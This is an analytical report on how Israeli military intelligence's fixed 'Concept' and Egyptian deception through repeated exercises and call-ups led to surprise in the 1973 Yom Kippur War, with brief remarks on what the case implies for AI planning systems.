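# The Israeli "Concept" of 1973: how a fixed intelligence assessment was exploited, and what it implies for AI military planners

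## Israel's warning system before October 1973

The Yom Kippur War began at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973, the holiest day of the Jewish year, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel simultaneously, Egypt across the Suez Canal and Syria on the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence had long held that Egypt would not go to war without the air power to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis came to call this assessment "the Concept". Until the early hours of 6 October, neither the high command nor the government expected a full-scale war, and most of the army was at home.

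The case also comes up in discussions of AI planners, which are systems that estimate what an opponent will do and recommend military dispositions or plans. In 1973, Israeli intelligence made its forecasts using a stable model of an opponent who could choose much of what Israel observed. An AI planner that learned a rival's habits by watching its forces in peacetime could be in the same position.

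The attack came close to breaking the Israeli lines. On the Golan, Israel had 177 tanks against Syria's 1,400, according to the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010). The Syrians had almost reached the edge of the Heights, above the Sea of Galilee, when Israeli reservists arrived and stopped them. By 10 October the Israelis had driven them off the Golan, and then advanced to within 40 kilometres of Damascus. In the south, the Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal, took many of the Israeli posts along it and held a strip of Sinai about 10 kilometres deep. The Israelis beat back a large Egyptian attack on 14 October, crossed the canal themselves and were 101 kilometres from Cairo when the fighting ended on 24 October.

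Israel had won militarily, but its public found the losses very hard to accept. Counts of the dead differ. This report uses the figure of 2,689 given in *Agranat Committee*, from the archives of the Israeli military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). The Israel State Archives puts the number of soldiers killed at about 2,656, and the Center for Israel Education gives 2,569.

### The lines after 1967

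In six days in June 1967, Israel took the Sinai peninsula up to the Suez Canal and the Gaza Strip on the Egyptian front, the Golan Heights from Syria, and the West Bank from Jordan. Gawrych estimates in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a 1996 study for the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, that the country grew fourfold. Sinai accounted for nearly all of the gain, with 23,622 square miles. The Golan added only 444, so a defender there had little ground to give up while waiting for reinforcements.

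The canal was a serious obstacle, 180 to 220 metres wide, with concrete walls along the water's edge. Israeli engineers raised sand ramparts 20 to 25 metres high behind it and built a chain of concrete strongpoints, the Bar-Lev Line, in 1968 and 1969. The War of Attrition, a long series of artillery duels, raids and air strikes, ended with a ceasefire in August 1970. The Israeli army then closed some of the strongpoints, leaving about 22 of the original 30. Israeli planners calculated that an Egyptian army would need at least 24 hours, and perhaps 48, to break through the sand and establish a sizable bridgehead.

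That estimate was badly wrong. Egyptian engineers had found that high-pressure water pumps could cut a passage through the rampart in two hours. They used the pumps in training exercises, but Gawrych writes that the Israelis apparently failed to see what this meant.

The Israeli army had two plans for the canal. Under the plan called Dovecote, regular troops alone would defeat a limited crossing at or near the waterline. The plan assigned some 300 tanks, 70 guns and 18,000 men. Only about 800 of the men would be in the strongpoints, with a brigade of 110 tanks close behind and two more armoured brigades further back. If the regulars could not cope, a plan called Rock would bring in two armoured divisions of reservists. Sinai gave the army a great deal of room to fall back and gain time, but under both plans it meant to hold the canal bank no matter what.

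### An army of reservists

Israel's founders chose a small standing army, made up largely of conscripts, and a much larger reserve. The Conversation's *Israel-Hamas war may not restore Israelis' support for military reserves* explains that the country had a small population and little money, and a standing force big enough to match the neighbouring armies would have tied up people and funds that the economy needed. By October 1973, according to the Modern War Institute's *Reconstitution Under Fire*, Israel had 75,000 people on active duty and could mobilize another 350,000. Its population was just over three million, so a full call-up took more than a tenth of its people away from ordinary life, which no government could do often or for long.

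The Egyptian and Syrian armies depended far less on reservists than Israel's did. They already stood at full strength on Israel's borders, facing a thin screen of Israeli regulars. They could therefore attack from a quiet front without a mass call-up, which Israel needed before it could defend itself properly.

At an emergency meeting in the prime minister's office at 08:05 on 6 October, the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, said that regulars made up 25 per cent of the army's strength and reservists 75 per cent, and that calling up all the reserve units would take 24 hours, according to minutes that the Center for Israel Education has translated in part. He wanted to call up 200,000 men at once. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, preferred to start with 50,000 to 60,000, because he thought the world would take a general mobilization to mean that Israel was starting the war.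 Elazar replied that people would say so anyway, and that it was better to have them say it and win. Prime Minister Golda Meir sided with Elazar.

Dayan's worry was reasonable. Calling up the reserves cost money and took people away from work, and it could alarm the other side or give it a pretext. Israel had good reasons to wait for solid evidence before mobilizing, but it needed that evidence at least a day before an attack.

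### The warning undertaking

*Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) lists early warning among the four core components of Israeli security doctrine, alongside deterrence, defence and decisive victory. Shapira quotes Ehud Barak, who wrote in 1985 as head of military intelligence that early warning was "the Archimedean lever" of the whole structure. Barak thought normal life in Israel would be inconceivable without early warning.

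In 1973 the director of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, known by its Hebrew acronym AMAN, assured the army that he would warn it of any enemy intention to launch an all-out war in time for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the surprise, found that the army had taken this warning undertaking as the "firm foundation" of its defence plans, and that there were no grounds for so absolute an assurance.

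Gawrych puts the promised warning at 48 hours. During those two days the air force was to attack the Arab air defences while the reservists mobilized and travelled to their fronts. Meir once asked how much warning she would get on the Egyptian front. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), intelligence answered that the warning would be operational as well as tactical, meaning she could expect notice of preparations for a campaign, not just signs of an imminent attack.

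The Concept was a judgement that Egypt and Syria were unlikely to attack. The warning undertaking was a separate claim that AMAN would find out and say so in time if they did decide to attack. In principle, the undertaking protected Israel against an error in the Concept, but the same officers were responsible for both. To honour the undertaking, they had to collect the signs of an attack two days ahead and recognise them as such, and they would be interpreting them with the Concept in mind. The undertaking was therefore likely to fail when Israel needed it because the Concept was wrong.

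Confidence in the undertaking also left gaps in the army's planning. Dovecote dealt with a limited crossing, and the Agranat Commission found no detailed plan for defending against an all-out attack on both fronts at once with no reservists yet in place. Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front lines, although AMAN still rated war extremely unlikely. But INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* argues, in a study of the last thirty hours before the war, that he and Dayan both misjudged the risk that the regulars would struggle to hold until the reserves came.

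At about 04:30 on 6 October, the army received a warning that the enemy would open fire at 18:00. That would have left thirteen and a half hours, far short of the 24 that Elazar needed for a full call-up. The attack came four hours earlier than predicted, leaving only nine and a half.

### A single estimate

AMAN was part of the army's General Staff, yet it assessed the intentions of foreign states for the whole government. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*, traces this arrangement to the state's earliest days and notes that it is unusual among liberal democracies, where civilian analysts commonly do such work. In 1963 a commission under Yigael Yadin and Ze'ev Sherf advised strengthening the foreign ministry's research department as a counterweight to AMAN and giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser. Levi Eshkol, the prime minister who inherited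 the advice, did not implement most of it.

Ten years later AMAN's research branch was still the only body in Israel that produced national intelligence assessments. The chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received the same estimate from it. Their agreement was weak evidence that the estimate was right, because they had not formed their views independently.

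Three AMAN officers are central to this account. Major General Eli Zeira had been director for only a year when the war broke out. The Agranat Commission called for his removal but still described him as an officer of outstanding intellect with great authority over his subordinates. Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev had run research since the autumn of 1967, and under him Yona Bendman headed the branch that studied Egypt.

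Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, under Zvi Zamir, ran agents abroad and passed on their reports, but it did not write the national estimate. Its most important Egyptian source was Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan met Zamir on the night before the war. The resulting telegram, in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, warned of an attack on both fronts on Saturday "towards evening".

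AMAN had to judge the intentions of two presidents, Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who had succeeded Nasser in 1970, and Hafez al-Assad of Syria. By April 1973 Sadat had formed a firm coalition with Assad, so that Israel would have to fight on two fronts.

Israel's leaders sometimes questioned AMAN's assessments. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* documents a consultation on 1 December, after reports that Egypt planned to renew the fighting. Zeira put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". Elazar accepted this but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Zamir had doubts about both men's evaluations and thought Egypt might make "a small war", though he too expected local incidents and no general offensive. Two days later, in cabinet, several ministers objected to relying so heavily on logic, and Meir said of war, "It isn't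 logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

That discussion was healthier than the word "monopoly" suggests, but the doubters lacked a second team of analysts to build a rival account of what Egypt was doing from the same reports. Although Meir could say that war might come, she had no other office to ask how likely it was or which of AMAN's assumptions it would drop.

### Indicators, false alarms and conditioning

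Analysts try to predict an attack by looking for indicators, which are observable events that suggest an attack is being prepared, such as troops moving towards a front. Few indicators are conclusive, because armies do many of the same things for an exercise or when they fear that the other side will strike first. Even on the morning of 6 October, Zeira told Meir that the Arab deployment fitted both defence and offence, though he added that there were now signs of offence.

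A false alarm is a warning or mobilization prompted by such signs that no attack follows. The term can be slightly misleading, because the opponent may have planned to attack and then changed his mind. In the weeks after the consultation of December 1972, for example, Israel received news that Sadat had backed away, for the moment, from a plan to open fire.

An opponent can deliberately condition an observer by repeating an action that looks threatening but turns out to be harmless, until the observer stops treating it as a warning. For example, an army might mass near the border every few months and go home each time. The observer must either mobilize each time, which costs money and working time, or stay put and get used to the sight. Israel was unusually exposed to this problem because three quarters of its army held civilian jobs.

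## What the Concept claimed and why it stopped being true

Amir Oren traces the Hebrew word for the Concept, *konzeptzia*, to the Eastern European languages of Israel's founders and gives its literal meaning as a set of interrelated working assumptions on a topic. Israelis later came to use it as an insult, meaning groupthink. The literal meaning fits the 1973 assessment rather well, because AMAN's assumptions depended on one another. Most of them were sound, but the one that failed does not appear in the usual statement of the Concept.

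### The two propositions

The Agranat Commission stated the Concept in two parts. Egypt would not go to war until it had "sufficient air power to attack Israel in depth", above all to paralyse the Israeli air force by striking the main airfields. Syria "would only launch an all-out attack on Israel simultaneously with Egypt".

Analysts could use the first part as a simple rule that Egypt would not start a war unless it could knock out Israel's airfields. They could therefore judge war improbable as long as Egypt lacked long-range strike aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The second part held that Syria would not fight alone, so the same judgment applied to the Golan. The estimate for both fronts thus depended on Egypt's weapons, and AMAN's forecast for Syria could be no better than its forecast for Egypt.

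The rule took no account of troops, so however many divisions Egypt moved to the canal, it would still imply that Egypt would not attack as long as the bombers and missiles were missing. The arrival of those weapons would have removed AMAN's main reason for ruling war out, but it would not have shown that war was coming.

Neither part of the Concept mentions Egypt's war aims, but the first part makes sense only if Egypt wanted a large war. AMAN assumed that Egypt was planning a major campaign to retake a large part of Sinai. Its army would then have to cross a wide desert under attack from the Israeli air force, with little hope of getting far unless Egypt disabled that air force first, which is why it would need strike aircraft. For a more limited war, Egypt might not have to disable the air force.

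Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017) lists hidden assumptions of this kind first among analytical pitfalls. They can be so ingrained in an organisation that its members treat them as fact. Brookings also gives a looser version of the Concept, in which the Arab states would not start a war that they could not win. INSS notes that later discussion has usually stressed this military side, in which Egypt knew Israel was stronger and feared a crushing defeat. The looser version depends on what counts as winning, and Brookings argues that Israelis thought of it in purely military terms.

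### Where the rule came from

AMAN based the rule on the Egyptian commanders' own thinking. On the first morning of the 1967 war, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground, and during the War of Attrition they struck deep inside Egypt. Egypt's commanders concluded that they needed weapons that could strike deep inside Israel, to disrupt Israeli air operations and deter raids on Egyptian cities. They sought heavy bombers, air-launched missiles and long-range surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet Union, which was wary of giving Egypt weapons with that range. When Egypt asked for the Tu-22 bomber, for example, it got the older Tu-16.

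Israel had extensive inside information about this. The Jerusalem Post's *Egypt wanted a limited war, Mossad reveals in declassified Yom Kippur docs* describes a book of Mossad records that includes material from Marwan. He gave Israel the protocols of Sadat's 1971 talks with Soviet officials in Moscow, which showed that Sadat meant to regain all of Sinai, by negotiation or by war. According to the same records, Egypt assumed until late 1972 that it could not consider war without particular advanced attack aircraft and long-range surface-to-surface missiles. Scholars have argued over whether Marwan was really working for Israel, and Uri Bar-Joseph concludes in *A Question of Loyalty* that he was.

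So AMAN got the Egyptian precondition from Egyptian sources at the highest level, not by asking what an Israeli general would do in Sadat's place. Avi Shlaim argues in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* that a theory so widely accepted among intelligence officers must have had some basis. Even the premise of a large war had documentary support, since the Moscow protocols referred to all of Sinai.

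Sadat's public conduct also fitted the Concept. He had declared 1971 the "year of decision", but it ended without an attack. According to the Israel State Archives, Elazar told the cabinet in December 1972 that fear of a military failure had held the Egyptians back at the end of that year. In July 1972 Sadat sent home all the Soviet advisers and military personnel in Egypt. *Anwar Al-Sadat's Grand Strategy in the Yom Kippur War* (Bean and Girard, 2001) links the expulsion to Moscow's refusal to supply the offensive weapons Sadat thought he needed for a military victory. Later alerts that passed without war also seemed to confirm the Concept, although Yoav Gelber disputes in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* that Egypt and Syria were about to attack in the spring of 1973.

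The Concept therefore described Egyptian policy well in 1971 and for much of 1972, but Sadat could change that policy without buying any aircraft.

### Sadat's limited war

By 1972 Sadat had strong reasons to stop waiting. Bean and Girard write that Egypt could not keep paying for a mobilized army while it earned nothing from the closed Suez Canal. Students had rioted over the lack of progress. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were improving, and neither wanted to disturb the Middle East. Israel was content with its new borders. Sadat thought that another year of failure would probably remove him from power.

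Sadat considered and rejected two kinds of war. A full offensive would have put too great a strain on the army and the economy and taken more time than he believed he had. Shelling and raiding had already failed between 1968 and 1970. The remaining option was to cross the canal, seize a piece of Sinai and hold it. Sadat expected this to destroy the general belief that Israel was invincible and to alarm Washington and Moscow, so that the United States would press Israel to negotiate. General Ahmed Ismail, whom Sadat made war minister in late 1972, drew up a plan to cross the canal, break the Bar-Lev Line and dig in on the far bank.

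The idea may have been older than the decision. *The Illusion of Defeat* (Meek, 2016) quotes Sadat's memoirs, in which he recalls telling Nasser that recapturing "even four inches of Sinai territory" would change the whole situation, provided that Egypt could not be dislodged. Nasser died in September 1970, so if Sadat remembered this correctly, he held the idea before the Moscow talks of 1971. Memoirs written after a success deserve some suspicion, but the passage is a reason not to treat the protocols as a complete account of what Sadat had in mind.

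Egypt's orders fit the limited aim. In *A Strategic Directive*, issued to Ismail on the eve of the war, Sadat (1973) told the armed forces to end the military deadlock by breaking the ceasefire, to inflict the greatest possible losses, and to work for the liberation of the occupied land "in successive stages". He named no line that the army had to reach. The International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) describes a consensus among scholars that Sadat wanted to jolt the peace process by starting a regional crisis, not to reconquer territory on a large scale. He still hoped to regain all of Sinai, but he no longer expected the army to do it alone.

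On the night before the war, Marwan described Egypt's military plan in the warning that Zamir sent home. According to the Israel State Archives' translation, the Egyptians would advance about 10 kilometres and try to hold there, and their next step would depend on the result. They did not at first intend to go as far as the line of the Sinai passes. Surface-to-air missiles, mainly Soviet SAM-2s, SAM-3s and SAM-6s, would protect the crossing. The Egyptian air force would attack targets only in Sinai unless Israel bombed deep inside Egypt.

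The telegram reported that twelve Egyptian fighter pilots were in the Soviet Union, training on the more modern MiG-23. The air force commander wanted them back before the war, but Sadat refused. Contrary to the Concept, he was about to attack without waiting for a new aircraft or even for the pilots learning to fly it.

The war was limited in its aims, but the attacking force was enormous, with almost the whole Egyptian army in the canal zone by then. "Limited war" could therefore refer to limited aims or to a small force, and this ambiguity may have misled people at the time. When Zeira assessed Egypt's options in December 1972, he considered a canal crossing, a war of attrition and small raids, such as landing a helicopter party in Sinai to fire a mortar at a military target. He worked up from small forces to large ones and rated the crossing least likely. He did not distinguish between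 a crossing that would go on to conquer Sinai and one that would stop after 10 kilometres.

### Why the forecast did not move

The change in strategy altered every step between Egypt's aim and the weapons that it needed.

| Step in the reasoning | War to retake Sinai | Limited crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Task of the Egyptian army | Advance across the peninsula | Take a strip about 10 km deep and hold it |
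| Place of the fighting | Mostly beyond the reach of missile batteries at the canal | Mostly under their cover |
| Task against the Israeli air force | Disable it at its bases | Keep it away from the canal |
| Weapons needed for that task | Long-range strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles | Air-defence missiles |
| Egypt's position in 1973 | Not enough of them | Plenty |
| Could Egypt go to war? | No | Yes |

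AMAN was still watching for the weapons in the middle column. An analyst who applied the rule in 1971 would have found no adequate strike force and concluded that war was unlikely. In September 1973 he would have found much the same and drawn the same conclusion, although the reason for it no longer held. He could not have learned this from his checks, because the rule did not cover air-defence missiles, the weapon that now mattered.

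Israel's leaders knew that Egypt's air defences had improved. At a meeting in December 1972, during a discussion of how Israel might hit back, Dayan pointed out that the Egyptians had better anti-aircraft weapons than before and that attacking from the air would certainly cost Israel planes and pilots. The better weapons were also evidence about whether Egypt could attack, but only for someone who already had a short advance in mind.

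A little arithmetic shows how much the unstated premise was worth. Suppose that Egypt has no strike force. The chance of war is then a weighted average:

P(war) = P(war if the aim is large) × P(aim is large) + P(war if the aim is limited) × P(aim is limited)

In an invented example, the probability that Egypt goes to war in the coming months is 2 per cent if it wants all of Sinai and 40 per cent if it wants only a foothold. An analyst who is certain that Egypt wants all of Sinai reports 2 per cent. If he allows one chance in four that it wants only a foothold, his estimate becomes 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25, or 11.5 per cent. That is nearly six times as high, although he has learned nothing new about Egypt's weapons or troops.

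The rest of the Concept held up well. Syria attacked at the same time as Egypt, as the second proposition required, and Marwan reported that Assad saw joining the Egyptians as his only chance of recapturing the Golan. AMAN was also right that Egypt could not defeat Israel militarily. But because AMAN had tied its Syrian forecast to its Egyptian one, its single error about Egypt left the Golan exposed too.

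### The Scud missiles

However, Egypt's long-range arsenal did grow in 1973. According to Bean and Girard, Moscow agreed in February to start sending the offensive arms it had withheld. These included a unit of Scuds, ballistic missiles that could reach deep into Israel from Egypt. The Mossad knew by June that the missiles were coming, and they arrived in late August with ten launchers. If Egypt had been waiting for surface-to-surface missiles, war should have started to look more likely even under the Concept.

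AMAN estimated that the Egyptians could not operate the Scuds before the first quarter of 1974, so it could go on believing that Egypt would not fight in 1973. It reportedly held this view despite information that the Scud unit would go on active duty at the start of October. In his warning of 5 October, Marwan agreed that the missiles were not yet operational and reported that Egypt would not use them in the attack.

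Whether the Scuds met the Concept's condition depends on how the condition is defined. In the Agranat Commission's version, Egypt needed enough air power to paralyse the Israeli air force, and ten launchers could hardly have kept Israel's airfields closed. By that definition, Egypt attacked without meeting the condition, so the first proposition was false. But Egypt also wanted long-range weapons to deter Israel from bombing the Egyptian interior, and a few missiles may be enough for that if the other side believes they work. In mid-October, after Israeli troops had crossed the canal, Sadat threatened to answer attacks deep inside Egypt with surface-to-surface missiles, and Dayan decided not to bomb economic targets the next day.

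Egypt's Scud unit fired only three missiles in the war, on 22 October, just before a ceasefire was due to begin. Sadat later wrote that he had ordered the launch. But according to Victor Israelyan, then a senior official in the Soviet foreign ministry, Soviet crews fired the missiles on the Soviet defence minister's authority, without Egypt's approval. If Israelyan was right, Egypt had no Scuds of its own to use even at the end of the war.

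The evidence better supports the stricter reading. A government waiting for its missiles would have waited a few more months and would probably have called its pilots home. Still, the deliveries should have made AMAN reconsider. Once the Scuds were in the country, even an officer who fully accepted the Concept could use it to rule out war only until early 1974 at best, and that date rested on an estimate of how fast missile crews could train.

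### Whether anyone reported the new strategy

Zamir maintained that the Mossad had told AMAN that Egypt's strategy had changed, and Zeira denied it. *40 Years Later* (Opall-Rome, 2013) describes a symposium in Tel Aviv where the two men appeared together for the first time after four decades of rival accounts and lawsuits. Zamir blamed the failure to heed the warnings on systemic dysfunction and a domineering head of military intelligence.

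The Mossad's records favour Zamir. The Jerusalem Post reports that by the end of 1972 Marwan had reported that the Egyptians were "leaning toward going to war even without the weapons". That is almost exactly the news that should have ended the Concept. But the Mossad is a party to the dispute and chose which records to publish, and "leaning toward" war is weaker than deciding on it.

According to the Israel State Archives, the prime minister's bureau received Mossad reports in November 1972 that Sadat, frustrated by the political stalemate, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then to prepare for a bigger operation. Zeira took part in the consultation that followed on 1 December, so he knew of claims that Egypt planned to fight soon with the weapons it had. This does not prove that he saw an explicit statement that Egypt had dropped its precondition.

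His own explanation of why Egypt might hold back was that the departure of the Soviet experts had made the Egyptians less confident in their strength, and that they feared a military failure would weaken them politically. Two days later he told the cabinet that opening fire would be "an illogical act".

Others at these meetings came much closer to Sadat's reasoning. Zamir expected Egypt to fight his "small war" together with Syria, and called it one "of the type for which they are preparing". Elazar said Egypt feared that the stalemate would continue unless there was fighting. Meir thought that Sadat's troubles at home, and his conclusion that Washington would not put pressure on Israel, might lead him to open fire alongside Syria to get things moving. These were broadly the reasons he went to war ten months later. Israeli leaders had therefore considered a political motive for war, so Brookings'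 picture of an Israel that could think of victory only in military terms is too simple. But nobody connected this motive with a plan for a large crossing with a shallow objective.

The same difficulty came up on the last night, when Zamir's side asked Marwan what sense it made to start a war now, and he said it made none. When they suggested that war would spoil Egypt's chances of an understanding with Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, he replied that nobody in Egypt hoped for anything from political contacts. That lack of hope in diplomacy explains why even a losing war could be worth fighting.

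Sadat's plan relied on a small military success making Washington press Israel on Egypt's behalf, but Bean and Girard point out that he never explained how this would happen. They suspect that he had nothing else left to try. An AMAN analyst who worked out the plan from Egypt's interests could reasonably have dismissed it as too risky.

### Two diagnoses

Shapira, who served for more than 25 years in Israeli military intelligence, blames AMAN's method of analysis. He argues that its analysts relied on experience and intuition, and above all on induction, or reasoning from past cases to the next one. Induction works well while an opponent behaves as before, but it is poor at detecting when he changes. Shapira thinks detecting such changes is the main job of strategic intelligence. He wants analysts to add deduction, working out what a hypothesis implies and testing it, and abduction, looking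 for the best explanation of a surprising fact.

This is persuasive about the premise but less persuasive about the rule. In daily use the Concept looked a lot like deduction: Egypt needs strike aircraft to fight, it has none, so it will not fight. The induction came earlier, in the belief that because Egypt had needed the aircraft in 1971, it still needed them in 1973. Better logic would not have helped an analyst who never re-examined that belief. The Agranat Commission found a similar problem in AMAN. Zeira had adopted the research branch's existing Concept and strengthened it. Shalev testified that he had been flexible and willing to reassess the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations always stayed within it.

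The rule would have been difficult to test, because only an Egyptian attack without strike aircraft could flatly refute the claim that Egypt would not attack without them. The premise was easier to test in peacetime. AMAN could have asked, for instance, how far Egyptian units advanced in training or whether their missile cover reached as far as they meant to go. It understood Egyptian capabilities fairly well but did not use that knowledge to work out what kind of war they suited.

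Zvi Lanir, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, distinguishes situational surprises from fundamental ones. In a situational surprise, the observer's general understanding is right but a detail is wrong, such as the time or place. In a fundamental surprise, he learns that his general understanding was wrong. Israel experienced both in October 1973. The four-hour error about when the attack would begin was situational, and one better report would have prevented it. The discovery that Egypt would start a war it expected to lose on the battlefield was fundamental. More reports of the usual kind could not have prevented that surprise, because AMAN would have interpreted them to fit its existing understanding.

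Lanir's distinction explains why an agency with such good sources could fail so badly, but it doesn't quite fit this case. A fundamental surprise should be one the victim could not have imagined beforehand, and Zamir and Meir had each imagined much of this one in December 1972. The surprise was fundamental for AMAN's research branch but less so for Zamir and Meir.

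## How exercises and false alarms made an attack look routine

AMAN also had a reason to discount war that did not depend on the Concept. For more than two years before October 1973, Egypt had talked of battle, moved equipment to the canal and called up reservists, and no attack had followed. That record alone could have led an officer to expect little from the next alarm.

Egypt planned part of this conditioning, and part was accidental. The two are hard to separate because Egyptian participants wrote their accounts after the surprise had succeeded and had good reason to say the accidents were planned.

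### Sadat's threats and the scare of 1972

Sadat had promised that 1971 would be decisive, but by January 1972 he was hinting that he had given up on the military option. Mansour (2023), in *Strategic deception in the October War*, written for the Egyptian *Al-Ahram Weekly*, presents this contradiction as part of a deception plan. But he also writes that the leadership's talk of imminent war in 1971 and 1972 was mainly a response to discontent at home. If so, Sadat was addressing Egyptians rather than trying to condition Israelis, but the Israelis also heard his promises and saw him break them.

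The alarm of late 1972 rested on Egyptian military moves and intelligence reports as well as speeches. Besides replacing his war minister, Sadat sent large quantities of advanced equipment to the canal zone, according to the Israel State Archives. The Mossad reported that he had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December, but cautioned that he might not go through with it. Dayan expected shooting incidents along the canal early in 1973 and was fairly sure that Syria would join in. Elazar raised the possibility of a combined attack by both countries but thought it improbable. In cabinet, Dayan accepted the logic of Zeira's assessment but pointed out that it left Egypt with no way out of its troubles, so the Egyptians might open fire at any time.

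No attack came, and the ceasefire on the canal held. Zeira's forecast had been the most dismissive, and it now looked like the best. The Mossad's source may well have been right about the order, but when a president drops a plan that an agent reported correctly, it is hard to tell a month later whether the agent was right or wrong.

### Blue-White

In April 1973 Israel again received reports of a coming attack, probably in mid-May. They described large Egyptian forces gathering west of the canal, with artillery and bridging equipment. That month Sadat told *Newsweek* that "the time has come for a shock". The Israeli army raised its alert level under the code name Blue-White.

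Tal Tovy describes the alert in a chapter of *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), a US Army collection on military deception. The Israeli army set up a new armoured division, moved emergency depots closer to the front and revised its plan for repelling an invasion on two fronts. Zeira insisted that war was very unlikely because Egypt still could not hit targets inside Israel. On 18 April he also said that if Egypt did intend to cross the canal, Israeli intelligence would know "a few days ahead of time" (Agranat report, cited in Edmondson, *Deception Through Perception*, 2020).

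In April 1973 Elazar prepared for a war he did not really expect, as he had in December 1972. That same month he and his deputy, Major General Israel Tal, presented the army's multi-year work plan, and both said they did not foresee war before mid-1977.

Historians disagree about how alarmed Israel was. The common account is that Egypt and Syria were about to attack and Israel deterred them, partly by calling up some reservists. Gelber rejects nearly all of this in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*. He argues from the minutes of government and general staff meetings that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent and that their measures were meant for the medium and long term. He agrees that the army called up reservists, but writes that it did so for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

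Gelber's version seems the better one. Minutes taken at the time are better evidence of what people expected than memories written down after October. Forming a new division also takes too long to be a likely response to an attack expected within weeks, and a chief of staff who foresaw war in 1977 was not expecting one in May.

If Israel had called up its reservists in the spring of 1973 to meet an attack that never came, the lost work and money would have been a reason to hesitate in October. But if they came for the parade, Blue-White cost less, and Israel learned little from it about the expense of a false mobilization. The army's work on the division and the depots was not wasted either, because both would be useful whenever war came. The more lasting damage was probably to the credibility of anyone who had taken the reports seriously.

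The middle of May passed quietly, the army returned to its normal state of alert, and Zeira's standing rose. But the quiet was poor evidence that he understood Egypt. Egypt might have held back because it would not fight without long-range weapons, as he believed. Israel's preparations might also have deterred Egypt, in which case Elazar deserved the credit, or Sadat might always have meant to wait until the autumn. Tovy thinks it is unclear whether Egypt intended to attack in May.

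Gelber argues that AMAN's condition for war under the Concept was met in April, when Libyan Mirages and Iraqi Hunters, both combat jets, arrived in Egypt. Israel could then no longer dismiss the possibility of war offhand. It shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA, and at the end of the discussions the government directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, close to the actual date of the attack, 6 October.

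Zeira could still reply that some borrowed aircraft were not enough. The Agranat Commission's wording of the Concept, "sufficient air power", is loose enough to allow that reply, and according to Tovy the prevailing view in Israel was that Egypt would have no operational strike capability before 1975 or 1976. The summer was quiet. Gelber writes that Israel ignored the directive when the time came to apply it.

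### The Egyptian plan

Egypt called its deception plan Operation Spark. Mansour traces it to May 1971, when Sadat made Ahmed Ismail head of General Intelligence and told him to prepare it. Military and intelligence chiefs discussed a first version on 1 July 1972, and Ismail began to carry it out when he became war minister that October. Tovy gives a shorter chronology, in which the team responsible for the deception started work only several months before the war and had to lull Israeli intelligence again after Israel's alert in the spring of 1973.

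Both chronologies could be right if the early work was only on paper. But by using the longer one, Mansour can count events that had other causes as deception. He includes the expulsion of the Soviet advisers, even though Sadat was quarrelling with Moscow over weapons. In his memoirs, as Edmondson quotes them, Sadat wrote only that the Soviet Union, the West and Israel had misinterpreted the expulsion and that their mistake "in fact served my strategy". He could have benefited from the mistake without having planned it.

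Tovy identifies two ideas behind the plan. One was *maskirovka*, the Soviet doctrine of military deception, which recommended going to war directly out of a large exercise. The exercise lets troops reach high readiness and move up to the front while the other side sees only manoeuvres. The Soviet army had prepared its invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 this way, so AMAN had a famous example from only five years earlier.

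The plan also depended on knowing what Israelis believed, so Sadat ordered a study of their thinking about security. Israel had never formally stated its doctrine, so the Egyptians worked from Israeli leaders' press interviews, which were plentiful because an election was due in October 1973. Meir, Dayan and Elazar all said publicly that the departure of the Soviet advisers had weakened Egypt.

Egypt could therefore learn from Israeli newspapers which beliefs to encourage. It is easier to persuade an opponent to keep a belief than to adopt a new one, which Rein calls the Magruder principle in his introduction to the collection. Egypt could also tell from the newspapers whether the deception was working, because they reported Egyptian statements and, soon afterwards, what Israeli officials had concluded from them.

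### Counting the exercises and call-ups

The exercises began in 1968, before Sadat was president and before anyone had drafted Operation Spark. Egypt's army needed them to learn how to cross a wide canal under fire. Published counts of the exercises and call-ups differ, and most depend on one book, *The Crossing of the Suez*, by Saad el-Shazly, Egypt's chief of staff during the war.

| Event | Count | Given by | Original source |
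|---|---|---|---|
| Canal-crossing exercises | Every spring and autumn from 1968 | Tovy | Book by Mohamed Heikal, an Egyptian editor |
| Canal-crossing exercises | At least one a year from autumn 1968 | Edmondson | Shazly's memoir and a study by Dani Asher |
| Call-ups of reservists in 1973, up to September | 22 | Edmondson | Shazly's memoir |
| Call-up of 27 September | About 140,000 men | Tovy | Shazly's memoir |
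| Further call-up on 30 September | No number given | Edmondson | Shazly's memoir |
| Reservists released on 4 October | 20,000 | Edmondson | Shazly's memoir |
| Reservists released on 4 October | "Many" | Tovy | Shazly's memoir |

Before the autumn of 1973, Israeli observers had seen the Egyptian army rehearse a crossing several times and then stop. The army would have held about ten exercises by then at two a year, or five at one a year.

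The call-ups were far more frequent, with twenty-two between January and the end of August, or about one every eleven days. They also varied in length, number of men and types of unit, so an analyst could not learn to single out one kind as dangerous. Shazly was well placed to know the figure, but he is a single witness describing his own success.

The famous release of reservists seems to have been fairly small. If Egypt called up 140,000 men on 27 September and sent 20,000 home on 4 October, it released one in seven and kept some 120,000, not counting those called up on 30 September. The Egyptian general staff also announced that the rest would go home when the exercise ended.

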